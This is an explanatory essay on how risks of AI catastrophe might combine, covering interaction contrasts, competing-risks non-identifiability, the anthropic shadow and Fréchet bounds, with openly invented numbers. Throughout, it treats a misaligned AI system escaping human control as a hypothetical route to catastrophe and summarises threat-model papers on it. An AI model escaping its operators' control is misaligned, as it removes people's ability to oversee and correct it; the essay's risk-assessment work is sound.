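# Estimating how AI risks interact when no catastrophe has been observed

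## What an interaction term measures

Artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to a catastrophe by several routes. A system might escape its operators' control, a terrorist group might use one to design a weapon, or two states might stumble into a war that automated systems make faster and harder to stop. An assessor can begin by giving each route a separate probability. An interaction term measures how far the effect of two routes together departs from their separate effects, which those probabilities leave out. Epidemiologists estimate such terms from patient records, but nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes because none has occurred.

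Suppose an assessor has estimated the probability of each of two routes and judged how dangerous each is on its own. To state the total risk, the assessor also needs the probability that both routes occur and the chance of catastrophe if they do. Writers on AI risk use the word "interaction" for both quantities, often in the same sentence, but basic probability theory distinguishes them.

### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

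In probability theory, an event is something that either happens or doesn't in a stated period. For example, "a misaligned AI system operates outside human control before 2040" is an event. "Misaligned" here means that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The *marginal probability* of an event is its probability regardless of what else happens. The *joint probability* of two events is the probability that both happen. The *conditional probability* of one event given another is its probability in the cases where the other happens.

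Suppose that out of 100 winter days in a village, 10 bring a storm and 5 bring a power cut. The marginal probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05. If 4 of the 5 power cuts fall on stormy days, the joint probability is 0.04, and the conditional probability of a power cut given a storm is 4 in 10, or 0.40. Multiplying 0.10 by 0.40 gives the joint probability, 0.04. This multiplication rule holds for any two events. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use it to write the risk of a permanent loss that accompanies an AI catastrophe as the probability of the catastrophe times the conditional probability of the loss given the catastrophe, and they note that this does not assume independence.

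Multiplying the two marginal probabilities in the village example gives 0.005, an eighth of the true joint probability. Multiplication gives the correct answer only if the events are independent, meaning that one occurring doesn't change the probability of the other. When the joint probability differs from the product of the marginals, the events show *dependence*. They may occur together more often than they would if they were independent, as storms and power cuts do, or less often.

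### Dependence and the interaction contrast

Dependence is how often two causes occur together, which is separate from what they do when they occur together. For example, if a villager relies on electric breathing equipment, an ambulance can fetch her during a power cut, and her equipment still runs when a storm closes the road. If both happen on the same day, she has neither the equipment nor the ambulance, and her danger is greater than the sum of the two separate dangers. This would be true even if storms and power cuts were independent.

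Epidemiologists have a measure for this. Write p11 for the chance of the bad outcome when both causes are present, p10 and p01 for the chance with only the first or only the second, and p00 for the chance with neither. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, start from the effect of both causes together, p11 − p00, and subtract the two separate effects, p10 − p00 and p01 − p00. What remains is

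IC = p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

*Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* uses the usual name for this quantity, the *interaction contrast* (IC). The causes are superadditive when the IC is positive, meaning their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and subadditive when it is negative. VanderWeele and Knol assume at this stage that the four chances reflect real effects of the causes, and consider later whether a hidden third factor produces the pattern.

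One recent hypothesis about AI involves both quantities. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that a war other than one between great powers makes it more likely that someone deploys a misaligned system or gives it risky powers, and also makes the system's behaviour harder to detect and its damage harder to limit. The first part is a claim of dependence, while the second, about harm once the system has been deployed or given those powers, is a claim about the interaction contrast. The paper calls this the most speculative of its three sub-hypotheses because there is little direct evidence of how conflict affects loss of control.

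Other statements are harder to sort. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, includes a comment that systems of many interacting AI agents are "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. This could mean that they make other failures more frequent, make each failure worse, or both, and an assessor would have to choose one reading to turn the comment into a number.

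### Two arguments that AI harms compound

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives the fullest argument for a positive interaction. A polycrisis is a cluster of crises that make one another worse. The model has three claims. The first, HARMS, is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and the spread of biological weapons. The second, INTERACTION, is that these together will do much greater harm than the sum of what each would do in isolation. The third, CATASTROPHE, is that the total harm could destroy humanity's long-term potential. INTERACTION is a verbal version of the interaction contrast that uses expected harm instead of the chance of catastrophe, and "much greater than" instead of a number.

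Bales gives two examples of how a pair-by-pair argument would go. Cyberattacks might leak the knowledge needed to build weapons, and inequality might leave people more open to disinformation. These are largely cases of dependence, where one harm brings on another. Bales's main argument is that some harms reduce a society's capacity to respond to any harm at all. This mechanism is more general, and it does bear on the contrast. Bales describes four ways it could happen.

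A harm does more damage than it would have done alone if an earlier one has left society less able to absorb it. Unemployment and inequality could break the social contract and feed unrest, which weakens the state. Responding to one stream of attacks could exhaust institutions needed in the next emergency, as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Wealthy people protected by private healthcare and gated communities could lose the incentive to act. Disinformation could make it harder for the public to agree on what the problem is.

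The mechanism is credible, and the Covid case shows at least that one emergency can use up the resources needed to respond to others. It is less clear whether the mechanism determines even the sign of the effect. Bales grants that harms can also offset one another, since a dramatic AI accident might prompt careful regulation that would limit other harms. Bales sets this possibility aside because the aim is to understand scenarios in which things go badly wrong, where the damaging interactions presumably dominate. That is fair for a threat model, but an interaction contrast averages over every case in which both harms occur, including those where the first harm frightens people into preventing the worst of the second. Bales claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve further study, and does not estimate the size of the effect.

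Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion using systems analysis, the study of how disturbances spread through connected parts. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event, with an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually erode the resilience of economic, political and military systems, until a trigger that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

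Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", named after its ingredients: manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. An AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, and already unstable markets crash. Populations divided by years of synthetic propaganda cannot agree on a response, governments turn inward, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

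In the terms above, this is a case of extreme superadditivity. Kasirzadeh holds that no single AI application in the scenario poses an immediate existential threat, so the separate effects are close to zero and nearly the whole danger lies in the combination. But the collapse happens because Kasirzadeh wrote the scenario that way, so the thought experiment illustrates what a large interaction would look like and gives no evidence that the real one is large. Kasirzadeh recognises this gap and closes the paper by calling for new methods of calculating how smaller risks combine and amplify, and for simulations to test the hypothesis. The scenario also involves time, which a table of causes marked "present" or "absent" leaves out, since ten years of slowly declining trust and one bad month would both count as "present".

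### An invented example

Neither argument provides a number, so the figures in this example are invented. They were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. Let M be the event that a misaligned AI system gets out of control in the period considered, with P(M) = 0.10. Let W be an AI-enabled conflict in the same period, with P(W) = 0.20. The chance of catastrophe is 0 if neither occurs, 0.05 if only M occurs, 0.03 if only W occurs, and an unknown r if both occur. The probability that both occur, q, is also unknown.

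M has a total probability of 0.10, and M and W occur together with probability q, so M occurs alone with probability 0.10 − q. Likewise, W occurs alone with probability 0.20 − q. Neither occurs with the remaining probability.

| What occurs (invented example) | Probability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither M nor W | 0.70 + q | 0 |
| M alone | 0.10 − q | 0.05 |
| W alone | 0.20 − q | 0.03 |
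| Both M and W | q | r |

The total risk is the sum, over the four rows, of the probability times the chance of catastrophe:

Total = (0.10 − q) × 0.05 + (0.20 − q) × 0.03 + q × r

Total = 0.005 + 0.006 + q × (r − 0.05 − 0.03)

Total = 0.011 + q × IC, where IC = r − 0.08

The first term, 0.011, is what an assessor gets by estimating the risk from each route separately and adding. The second term is everything the separate assessments miss, and it depends on the two unknowns, q and IC, only through their product. If the routes never coincide, q is 0 and it makes no difference how deadly the combination would have been, while if IC is 0, it makes no difference how often they coincide. The second result holds even when the risks are strongly dependent because, with the marginal probabilities fixed, each extra case of overlap removes one case of M alone and one of W alone. This replaces a 0.05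 chance and a 0.03 chance with a single chance of 0.08, so the sum doesn't change.

Because the interaction adds q × IC to the total risk, different combinations of q and IC can give the same total. Suppose M and W are independent, so that q = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, and the combination is very dangerous, with r = 0.58 and so IC = 0.50. The total is 0.011 + 0.010 = 0.021. Now suppose conflict makes loss of control more likely, so that q = 0.05, but the combination is less dangerous, with r = 0.28 and so IC = 0.20. The total is again 0.021. Even perfect knowledge of the total would not distinguish the two cases.

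The two worlds would still need different policies. In the second world, the probability of M is 0.25 if there is a conflict and about 0.06 if there is none. Rules that stopped armies from rushing unsafe systems into service could weaken that link. If they lowered q to 0.02 without changing either marginal probability, the total would fall from 0.021 to 0.015. The first world has no such link, so the total would fall only if the combination became less deadly or one of the routes became rarer.

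P(M) = 0.10 is the probability of losing control of a system whether or not there is a conflict, so it already includes the wartime cases. A forecaster who pictures a peaceful world while estimating M will instead report the probability of M given no W, which is about 0.06 in the second world. Using that figure as P(M) understates the risk even before interaction is considered.

### Adding and multiplying

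The interaction contrast compares the combination with a sum. One could equally compare it with a product, and the two comparisons can point in opposite directions. VanderWeele and Knol show this with data on lung cancer from a 1986 study. The risk was 0.0011 for people who neither smoked nor had exposure to asbestos, 0.0067 with asbestos only, 0.0095 with smoking only, and 0.0450 with both. On the additive scale the contrast is

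0.0450 − 0.0095 − 0.0067 + 0.0011 = 0.0299

which is positive, so smoking and asbestos together do more than the sum of their separate effects. The multiplicative scale works with risk ratios, which divide each risk by the risk with neither cause. Smoking alone multiplies the risk by about 8.6 and asbestos alone by about 6.1. If the two simply multiplied, people with both would have a risk about 53 times the baseline. They have about 41 times. VanderWeele and Knol's measure of multiplicative interaction is the actual ratio over the expected one,

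(p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01) = 0.78

and a value below 1 means a negative interaction. The same four risks are thus superadditive and less than multiplicative. Neither calculation contains a mistake.

VanderWeele and Knol report that this holds generally. If two causes both affect the outcome and don't interact on one of these scales, they must interact on the other. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, make the same point about experiments that randomly assign patients to one treatment, another, both or neither. Saying that AI risks interact, without specifying a scale, therefore conveys very little information, because it follows from the fact that each risk affects the outcome. Bales's claim is informative because it specifies the comparison, a sum.

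The case for the additive scale is stronger when the aim is to make decisions about risk. Suppose a programme can remove asbestos from a limited number of homes. Among smokers, removal lowers the risk from 0.0450 to 0.0095, which prevents about 35 cancers per thousand people. Among non-smokers, it prevents between 5 and 6. Yet removal divides the risk by 6.1 for non-smokers and by only 4.7 for smokers, so a programme that chose homes by risk ratio would prevent fewer cancers. The same reasoning applies to the invented example, where preventing the conflict lowers the chance of catastrophe by r − 0.05 if a misaligned system is loose and by 0.03 if none is. The difference between these reductions is r − 0.08, the interaction contrast. The multiplicative measure is undefined in this example because it requires dividing by the chance of catastrophe with neither route, which is 0.

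If two routes can each cause catastrophe independently, their additive contrast is below zero. Suppose M and W both occur, and each brings its own separate chance of catastrophe. The chance of escaping both is 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9215, so r is 0.0785 and IC is −0.0015. The contrast is slightly negative because in some cases either M or W alone would have been enough to cause the catastrophe. The difference from zero is trivial when the probabilities are small, but if each route had a 0.5 chance of causing catastrophe, the contrast would be −0.25.

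The choice of scale also affects how to read formal models of AI risk. Sienicki and Sienicki define a score for each pathway to catastrophe, starting with a weighted sum of factors, such as a system's autonomy and its access to outside tools, and their pairwise interactions. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, then maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. They warn that a positive interaction coefficient in the sum does not guarantee a positive interaction in the final score.

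To illustrate with invented figures, if each of two factors adds 2 to the sum, the sum starts from 0, and the interaction coefficient is 0.5, the score is 0.50 with neither factor, 0.88 with either one and 0.99 with both. The contrast is about −0.27 despite the positive coefficient, because one factor alone already brings the score near its ceiling. If the sum starts from −5 instead and the coefficient is zero, the contrast is about +0.18. Sienicki and Sienicki have not calibrated the coefficients to any data and do not present the score as a probability. Even a calibrated coefficient would have to be converted to the additive scale before it could be included in the total.

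### More than two routes

Two routes have one interaction term, while ten routes have 45 for the pairs alone. Larger groups need their own terms, because three routes together may have an effect that none of the three pairs among them has. On the additive scale, *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* expresses the excess of the joint effect over the separate effects as the sum of the terms for all the pairs, triples and larger groups. Ten routes can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and excluding the one with no routes and the ten with a single route leaves 1,013 possible interaction terms.

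Each interaction term enters the total as IC did in the example, multiplied by the probability that all the routes in its group occur. The ten marginal probabilities do not determine these joint probabilities. A complete account would therefore need 1,013 interaction terms and 1,013 joint probabilities, in addition to the separate risks that assessors usually discuss.

The number of interaction terms depends on how the list of routes is drawn up. Bales points out that any harm can be divided more finely, and that usefulness is the only basis for deciding where to stop. Splitting one of the ten routes into two raises the number of interaction terms from 1,013 to 2,036. Merging two routes lowers it, and any interaction between them is then counted as part of the merged route's own danger.

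Keeping the 45 pairwise terms and setting those for larger groups to zero is a reasonable simplification for many problems, but it works worst for cases like the accumulative hypothesis. Kasirzadeh's scenario has five ingredients, which form 10 pairs and 16 larger groups. If a society could survive any four of them but not all five, every pairwise term would be zero and the term for the group of five would account for all of the risk.

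## Why a record without catastrophes leaves the term undetermined

Interaction terms for AI catastrophes are hard to estimate for three reasons. The record is short. Even a long record might not separate the interaction from the other quantities that affect the total risk. And if a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Waiting lengthens the record but doesn't remove the other two difficulties.

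### Identified and unidentified parameters

A *parameter* is a number that describes the process behind some data, such as the chance that a coin lands heads. A parameter is *identified* if different values of it always give different probability distributions of the observable data, in which case unlimited data would reveal the true value. If two values give the same distribution, the parameter is *not identified*. For example, someone who knows only the area of a rectangle cannot work out its width, however accurately the area is measured, because a square and a long thin strip can have the same area.

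The invented example has the same problem. Suppose its figures apply to each year separately, and the record shows only whether a catastrophe occurred that year. The two cases compared earlier (q = 0.02 with IC = 0.50, and q = 0.05 with IC = 0.20) have the same total risk, so any record is equally probable under both. If the other figures in the example are known, unlimited data would determine the product q × IC (0.010) but not q or IC individually. The joint probability q could be anywhere from about 0.011 to 0.10, with IC falling from 0.92 to 0.10 as q rises. A Bayesian analyst can assign probabilities to these combinations, but the catastrophe record won't change their relative odds.

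Whether a parameter is identified depends on what people can observe. If observers also noted each year whether a misaligned system was loose (M) and whether there was an AI-enabled conflict (W), then over a long record the share of years with both would give q. The share of those years that ended in catastrophe would give r, the chance of catastrophe when both occur, and therefore IC. But the actual record is short and contains no catastrophes.

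### What ten clear years allow

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is p in every year and the years are independent. The chance that one year is clear is 1 − p, so the chance that n years are all clear is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times:

P(no catastrophe in n years) = (1 − p)^n

An annual risk of 10% would leave ten clear years about 35% of the time, so ten clear years are weak evidence against it. To get an upper limit, statisticians look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives

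p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 10 this is 0.26, so ten years without a catastrophe are consistent with an annual risk of up to about 26% at 95% confidence. If the true annual risk were above 26%, ten such years in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. The 95% confidence level doesn't mean that the risk has a 95% probability of being below 26%.

For long records, the equation simplifies to approximately p = 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. This is because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, when p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is about 3. The limit is about 3% after a hundred years without a catastrophe and 0.3% after a thousand. At ten years the rule gives 30%, which is a little too high.

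The annual risk from AI probably has not been constant, since the systems of ten years ago could do far less than today's. If AI systems have been capable of causing a catastrophe for only the last two years, n is 2 and the limit rises to 78%.

In the invented example the total risk is 0.011 + q × IC, so a limit on the total also limits the product q × IC. M and W cannot occur together more often than M occurs, so q is at most 0.10. Since r is at most 1, IC is at most 0.92, and the product is therefore at most 0.092. Ten clear years limit the product only to 0.26 − 0.011, or about 0.25, so they rule out no value that the example allows. It would take 28 clear years to begin to rule any out.

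A hundred years without a catastrophe would cap the product at about 0.0185, but how far that limits the interaction contrast (IC) depends entirely on q. If q is 0.10, IC can be at most about 0.19. If q is 0.05, IC can be as high as 0.37. If M and W are independent, so that q is 0.02, the cap allows any value of IC up to its maximum of 0.92, and the combination of M and W could still be certain to lead to a catastrophe.

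Noting the routes separately would help less than one might expect, because only the years with both M and W bear on r. When q is 0.02, a century contains about two such years. If both passed without a catastrophe, r could still be as high as 0.78, and if there were no such years, r could be anything from 0 to 1. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, have a model of natural disasters with the same feature. Each of N possible disasters occurs with probability α and, if it occurs, kills all observers with probability β. The probability that observers survive and find k disasters in their past is

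(N choose k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k

where "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k disasters out of N. When k is 0, the last factor equals 1 and β drops out. A past without disasters is evidence about how often they happen, but gives no information about how deadly they are.

### A limit is not an estimate

An upper limit of 26% is easy to misread as a forecast of 26%. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examines a similar confusion in the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that the collider might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with the matter around it until it consumed the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause comparable collisions in nature, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars are not being destroyed at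 any noticeable rate. One group used the observed rate of supernovae to derive an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the risk from ten years of operation.

Kent objects that the absence of an expected effect puts an upper bound on the risk but gives no information about its actual value below that bound. The evidence was consistent with a risk of exactly zero, which current theory implies, and also with a risk equal to the bound. Kent therefore proposes a worst-case test, asking whether we would go ahead if we knew that the risk equalled the bound. With a world population of 6 billion, a risk of 2 in 100 million means an expected 120 deaths, and Kent doubts that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

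The physicists had also claimed that their result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years, or 50 million runs of ten years each. If every run carried a risk equal to the bound, the Earth would more likely than not be destroyed during that time. Their evidence excluded only a high chance of early destruction.

The AI record fails Kent's test by a wide margin, since nobody would accept a 26% annual risk of catastrophe. Ten years without a catastrophe alone can't justify confidence in safety, but they aren't evidence that the risk is close to 26%. Likewise, a clean record sets a loose upper limit on the interaction but no lower limit, so the contrast could be zero or negative.

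### How much data an interaction needs

Even if catastrophes had occurred and observers had noted which routes were present each time, estimating the interaction would usually take more data than estimating the separate effects. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, works this out for an experiment on N people, half men and half women, in which half of each sex receives a treatment. The main effect is the average outcome with treatment minus the average without, and each average covers N/2 people. The interaction is the difference between the treatment effect in men and the treatment effect in women, so it combines four averages, each covering only N/4 people.

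The *standard error* of an estimate measures how far it typically falls from the truth. If σ is the spread of individual outcomes, the two standard errors are

Main effect: 2σ/√N

Interaction: 4σ/√N

The standard error for the interaction is twice as large as the main effect's. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, halving one takes four times as many people. Gelman then supposes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect, as when a treatment has an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in the other. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people again, so the interaction needs 16 times the sample that the main effect does.

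An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting that interaction. The few experiments that did detect it would overestimate its size more than threefold on average, because only an unusually high estimate would be distinguishable from noise.

The figure of 16 depends on these assumptions. In a follow-up under the same title, Gelman (2023) shows that the factor falls to 4 if the interaction is as large as the main effect, and to 1 if it is twice as large. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into 12 types by shape, because the size researchers should expect depends on the shape.

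The required sample size also depends on how the separate effects are defined. Gelman averages the treatment effect over both sexes, while the interaction contrast compares the combination with the effect of each cause when the other is absent. Estimating one of these separate effects uses only half the sample, so its standard error is larger. An interaction half as large as that effect then needs 8 times the sample that the effect itself needs.

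Gelman's four groups are equal in size, but in the invented AI example, only 2% of years have both M and W if the two are independent. If outcomes were equally variable in all four groups, this imbalance alone would raise the required sample more than fourfold.

### When only the first fatal cause is visible

More data would reduce all of these errors, but no amount of a certain kind of data can answer some questions about dependence. Statisticians came across these questions when studying *competing risks*, where an animal is exposed to several diseases but can die of only one.

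Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, assumes that each animal has a potential survival time for every disease, which is the age at which that disease would kill it if there were no others. Observers see only the shortest of these times and the disease that caused the death. From enough deaths, they can estimate the *crude* probabilities, the chances that an animal lives past a given age and then dies of a particular disease. But they usually want the *net* probabilities, the chances of living past that age if only one disease existed, because these would show the effect of curing the others.

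If the potential survival times are independent, the crude probabilities determine the net ones. Tsiatis proved that the crude probabilities cannot show whether the times are independent, because any set of crude probabilities, even one produced by strongly dependent diseases, could also be produced by independent survival times.

The proof constructs the independent version. At each age, take the rate at which animals are dying of disease i and divide it by the proportion still alive:

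r_i(t) = (rate of deaths from disease i at age t) / (proportion alive at age t)

In a hypothetical second population, every animal carries one alarm clock per disease. The clocks run independently, each rings at its disease's rate r_i(t), and the animal dies of the disease whose clock rings first. Among the animals alive at any age, deaths from each disease then occur at the same rate as in the real population. The two populations therefore have the same proportion alive at every age and the same number of deaths from each disease. An observer who sees only ages and causes of death cannot tell the two populations apart.

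Tsiatis warns researchers who assume independence that a good fit to the data doesn't support the assumption, because some independent model always fits. Wrongly assuming independence can cause a large error. In one version of Tsiatis's numerical example, 37% of animals would live to age 10 if the first disease were the only one, but an otherwise faultless analysis that assumed independence would give 14%.

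Without assuming independence, we can still use the data to confine the answer to a range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 animals out of 100 die of disease A within a year and 10 die of disease B. If A had not existed, at least 10 animals would still have died of B. The most that could have died of B is 30, if every animal killed by A would otherwise have died of B within the year. The probability of dying of B without A therefore lies between 0.10 and 0.30. Peterson published bounds of this form in 1976. Assuming independence would give a single figure of about 0.11 (if the two diseases kill in the same ratio all year), close to the bottom of the range.

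Bedford and Meilijson (1997), in *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables*, write the bounds for any age x as

P(dies of B by age x) ≤ P(B alone would kill by age x) ≤ P(dies of anything by age x)

As they explain, when ages at death vary continuously, nobody can tighten these bounds at a single age without a further assumption. Considering all ages together, however, rules out some survival curves that lie between the bounds at every age. This is because the gap between the left-hand side and the true value consists of animals that A killed first and that B would have killed by age x, and that group cannot shrink as x increases.

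The problem arises with human deaths too. *Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer* notes that the age-adjusted US death rate from cancer was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s, although President Nixon had declared war on the disease in 1971. Over the same period, deaths from cardiovascular disease fell sharply. If the people saved by better heart treatment were also prone to cancer, medicine could have made progress against cancer that the death rate doesn't show. Death records alone cannot determine how much progress there was, so the paper derives bounds on the trend.

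### What covariates can recover

Researchers often know more about a person than the age and cause of death, such as whether the person smoked or had high blood pressure. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, showed that such information, which statisticians call *covariates*, can reverse Tsiatis's conclusion. In the simplest version of their model, a person's covariates multiply each risk by some factor without changing how that risk develops over time. The factors for the two risks must also vary separately, over the whole range from almost zero to very large.

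Heckman and Honoré first use this variation to find the factors. They compare early death rates across people with different covariates, because soon after the start of the study hardly anyone has died and competition between the risks has not yet distorted who remains. People for whom one factor is almost zero face practically only the other risk, so their deaths show what that risk does alone. The other combinations of factors show how the two risks depend on each other, so Heckman and Honoré do not have to assume a particular form for that dependence.

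The method works because some people face almost none of one risk. Their records come close to showing what would happen if that risk didn't exist, which no death record can show directly. The method needs many cases that vary widely. Companies, countries and computer networks could in principle provide these for smaller AI accidents. For a global catastrophe there is only one world, so nobody can compare it with an otherwise identical one in which conflict is almost impossible.

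### Catastrophes that end the record and catastrophes that do not

Tsiatis's theorem would apply exactly to a visitor who examined thousands of planets where civilisations had died out, and who could establish only when each one ended and whether the cause was a misaligned system or a war. However many planets there were, the visitor could not tell how many of the civilisations destroyed by a misaligned system would soon have destroyed themselves in a war. So the visitor could not say how much longer those civilisations would have lasted if they had solved misalignment, which a government would want to know before paying for a solution.

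The visitor would learn more from traces of what was happening before the end. If ruins and archives showed which planets had a war under way when a system escaped control, the visitor could see how often the two coincided and how often the coincidence was fatal. Tsiatis recommends something similar for medicine and quotes the statistician Chiang, who asked whether people with a certain heart disease are more likely to die of pneumonia than people without it. Answering that requires observing the heart disease while the patient is alive. The theorem covers causes that can be observed only when they kill, but M and W might both be observable well before any catastrophe.

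If a catastrophe left survivors, they could count how often a second one followed, but that frequency would describe a world that has already had one catastrophe. Applying it to a world that has had none would need a further assumption, because the first catastrophe would change the conditions for the second. It might exhaust the institutions that respond to emergencies, as Bales fears, or frighten governments into strict regulation.

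### The anthropic shadow

The remaining difficulty is that people can only study a past they survived, which hides some disasters from view. Ćirković and colleagues call these hidden disasters the *anthropic shadow* and argue that missing them makes historical estimates of some risks too low.

Their simplest model has one possible disaster, such as a very large volcanic eruption, in a stretch of the human past. The eruption occurs with probability P, and if it does, humanity survives with probability Q. Given that humanity exists today, the probability that the eruption occurred is

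PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is about 0.09. Survivors would find signs of an eruption in only about one such stretch out of 11, although the true chance was one in two, so an estimate based on their own past would be 5.5 times too low. The understatement grows as Q falls. For a disaster that nobody could survive, Q is 0, and the paper concludes that historical frequencies deserve no confidence.

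Survivors in a dangerous world do see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest, but Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that such a world is also unlikely to have survivors. Survival is therefore evidence that the world is not so dangerous. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel, and that a long record is as reliable a guide to the rate of disasters as a long series of coin tosses is to the bias of a coin.

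An invented example shows the cancellation. Suppose the record covers 11 stretches of time and contains one eruption, which humanity survived. The chance of an eruption in each stretch, P, is either 0.5 or 1/11, and the chance of surviving an eruption, Q, is 0.1. Among worlds with survivors, this record is about 3.9 times as common under the high rate as under the low one, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But humanity is about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 stretches under the low rate. Together, the evidence favours the low rate by about 72 to 1. Ignoring survival and comparing only how likely each rate is to produce one eruption in 11 stretches gives the same ratio.

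The dispute is about whether people can count their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed anything else. Thomas compares the argument for the anthropic shadow to a story about a net with six-inch holes. Someone who catches only large fish in it learns nothing about small ones, because they would have slipped through. But if the maker designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is itself evidence that there are no small fish. The right conclusion depends on what a person's whole evidence supports, not on whether different evidence was possible.

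Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's past but whose existence doesn't depend on it. The Martian could have observed the end of life on Earth and did not, so she can count life's survival as evidence. Thomas holds that people on Earth, who know the same facts, should reach the same conclusion. That seems right for a model of this kind, where survival is much less likely in the dangerous world.

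This argument matters very little for AI. Ćirković and colleagues are mainly concerned with natural hazards, for which people search millions of years of geological evidence, and they note that the distant past is generally a poor source of information about hazards that humans create. Also, not every AI catastrophe would kill everyone. Their formula implies that the record understates a catastrophe's probability by a factor of only 1.1 if that probability is 0.1 per year and humanity has a 0.9 chance of surviving it.

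The effect could be largest for an AI catastrophe that nobody survives. If Thomas is right, ten years without a catastrophe still cap the annual risk at about 26%. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, those ten years provide no evidence, and the cap is 100%. In the invented example, neither cap rules out any possible value of the interaction.

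## What the separate probabilities imply about the joint one

The record of catastrophes barely limits q, the probability that both routes occur, but the marginal probabilities limit it more. An assessor who has estimated the probabilities of M (a misaligned AI system out of control) and W (an AI-enabled conflict) has already ruled out many values of q, because q cannot exceed the smaller of the two.

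### The Fréchet bounds

Two events divide the possibilities into four cells. Write a for the probability of M and b for the probability of W:

| | W occurs | W does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M occurs | q | a − q | a |
| M does not occur | b − q | 1 − a − b + q | 1 − a |
| Total | b | 1 − b | 1 |

No cell can contain a negative probability, so each of them sets a limit on q. The two cells in the top row require q to be at least 0 and at most a. The cell for W alone requires q to be at most b, and the cell for neither requires it to be at least a + b − 1. Together,

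max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b)

The probability of at least one event is the sum of the three cells other than "neither", which comes to a + b − q. It is largest when q is smallest, and the reverse, so

max(a, b) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, a + b)

These are the *Fréchet bounds*. In their 2004 review for engineers, *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues trace the first pair to George Boole in 1854. They credit Fréchet with proving in 1935 that nobody can tighten either pair without information about dependence.

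In the invented example, where a is 0.10 and b is 0.20, q lies between 0 and 0.10, and the chance of at least one route lies between 0.20 and 0.30. If the routes were independent, q would be 0.02 and the chance of at least one would be 0.28.

The joint probability can take either extreme value and anything in between. Marginal Revolution's *The Frechet Probability Bounds* illustrates this with a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a demon who chooses which numbers trigger each event. Suppose that M occurs when the number is below 0.10. If W occurs when the number is above 0.80, the two events never coincide and q is 0. If W occurs below 0.20 instead, it occurs whenever M does and q is 0.10. If W occurs between 0.08 and 0.28, the overlap is 0.02, the same as under independence. The marginal probabilities are the same in all three cases, so they cannot show which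 numbers trigger W. When the two probabilities sum to more than 1, the demon cannot keep the events from overlapping. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, for example, sum to 1.2, so the overlap must be at least 0.2.

Real cases can come close to either end. Ferson and colleagues note that components from the same vendor, with the same repair history, may fail at almost the same time. They also describe two redundant safety systems, one of which always activates first and so takes most of the wear, making both less likely to fail at once. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, considers a case in which humanity faces at most one of two dangers, an unfriendly artificial general intelligence or the "great filter", a hypothetical obstacle that stops almost all civilisations from spreading into space. The probability that both dangers are real would then be 0, however worrying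 the evidence for each.

Some assessors prefer to express dependence as a correlation, a number that people usually expect to run from −1 to 1. For two events it is

correlation = (q − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The denominator in the invented example is 0.12, so the correlation must lie between about −0.17, when q is 0, and about 0.67, when q is 0.10. An expert who put the correlation at 0.8 would be implying that M and W occur together with probability 0.116, which is higher than M's own probability of 0.10. Ferson and colleagues show the same restriction for events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22, whose correlation must lie between −0.339 and 0.831.

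### "At least one" and "all together"

For n events with probabilities p1 to pn, the bounds become

max(p1, …, pn) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p1 + … + pn)

max(0, p1 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(p1, …, pn)

A sum of n probabilities can't be more than n times the largest of them, so the upper bound on the chance that at least one event occurs is at most n times the lower bound, however the events depend on each other. The bounds on the chance that all the events occur have no such limit on their ratio. If the events are rare, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is the probability of the rarest event.

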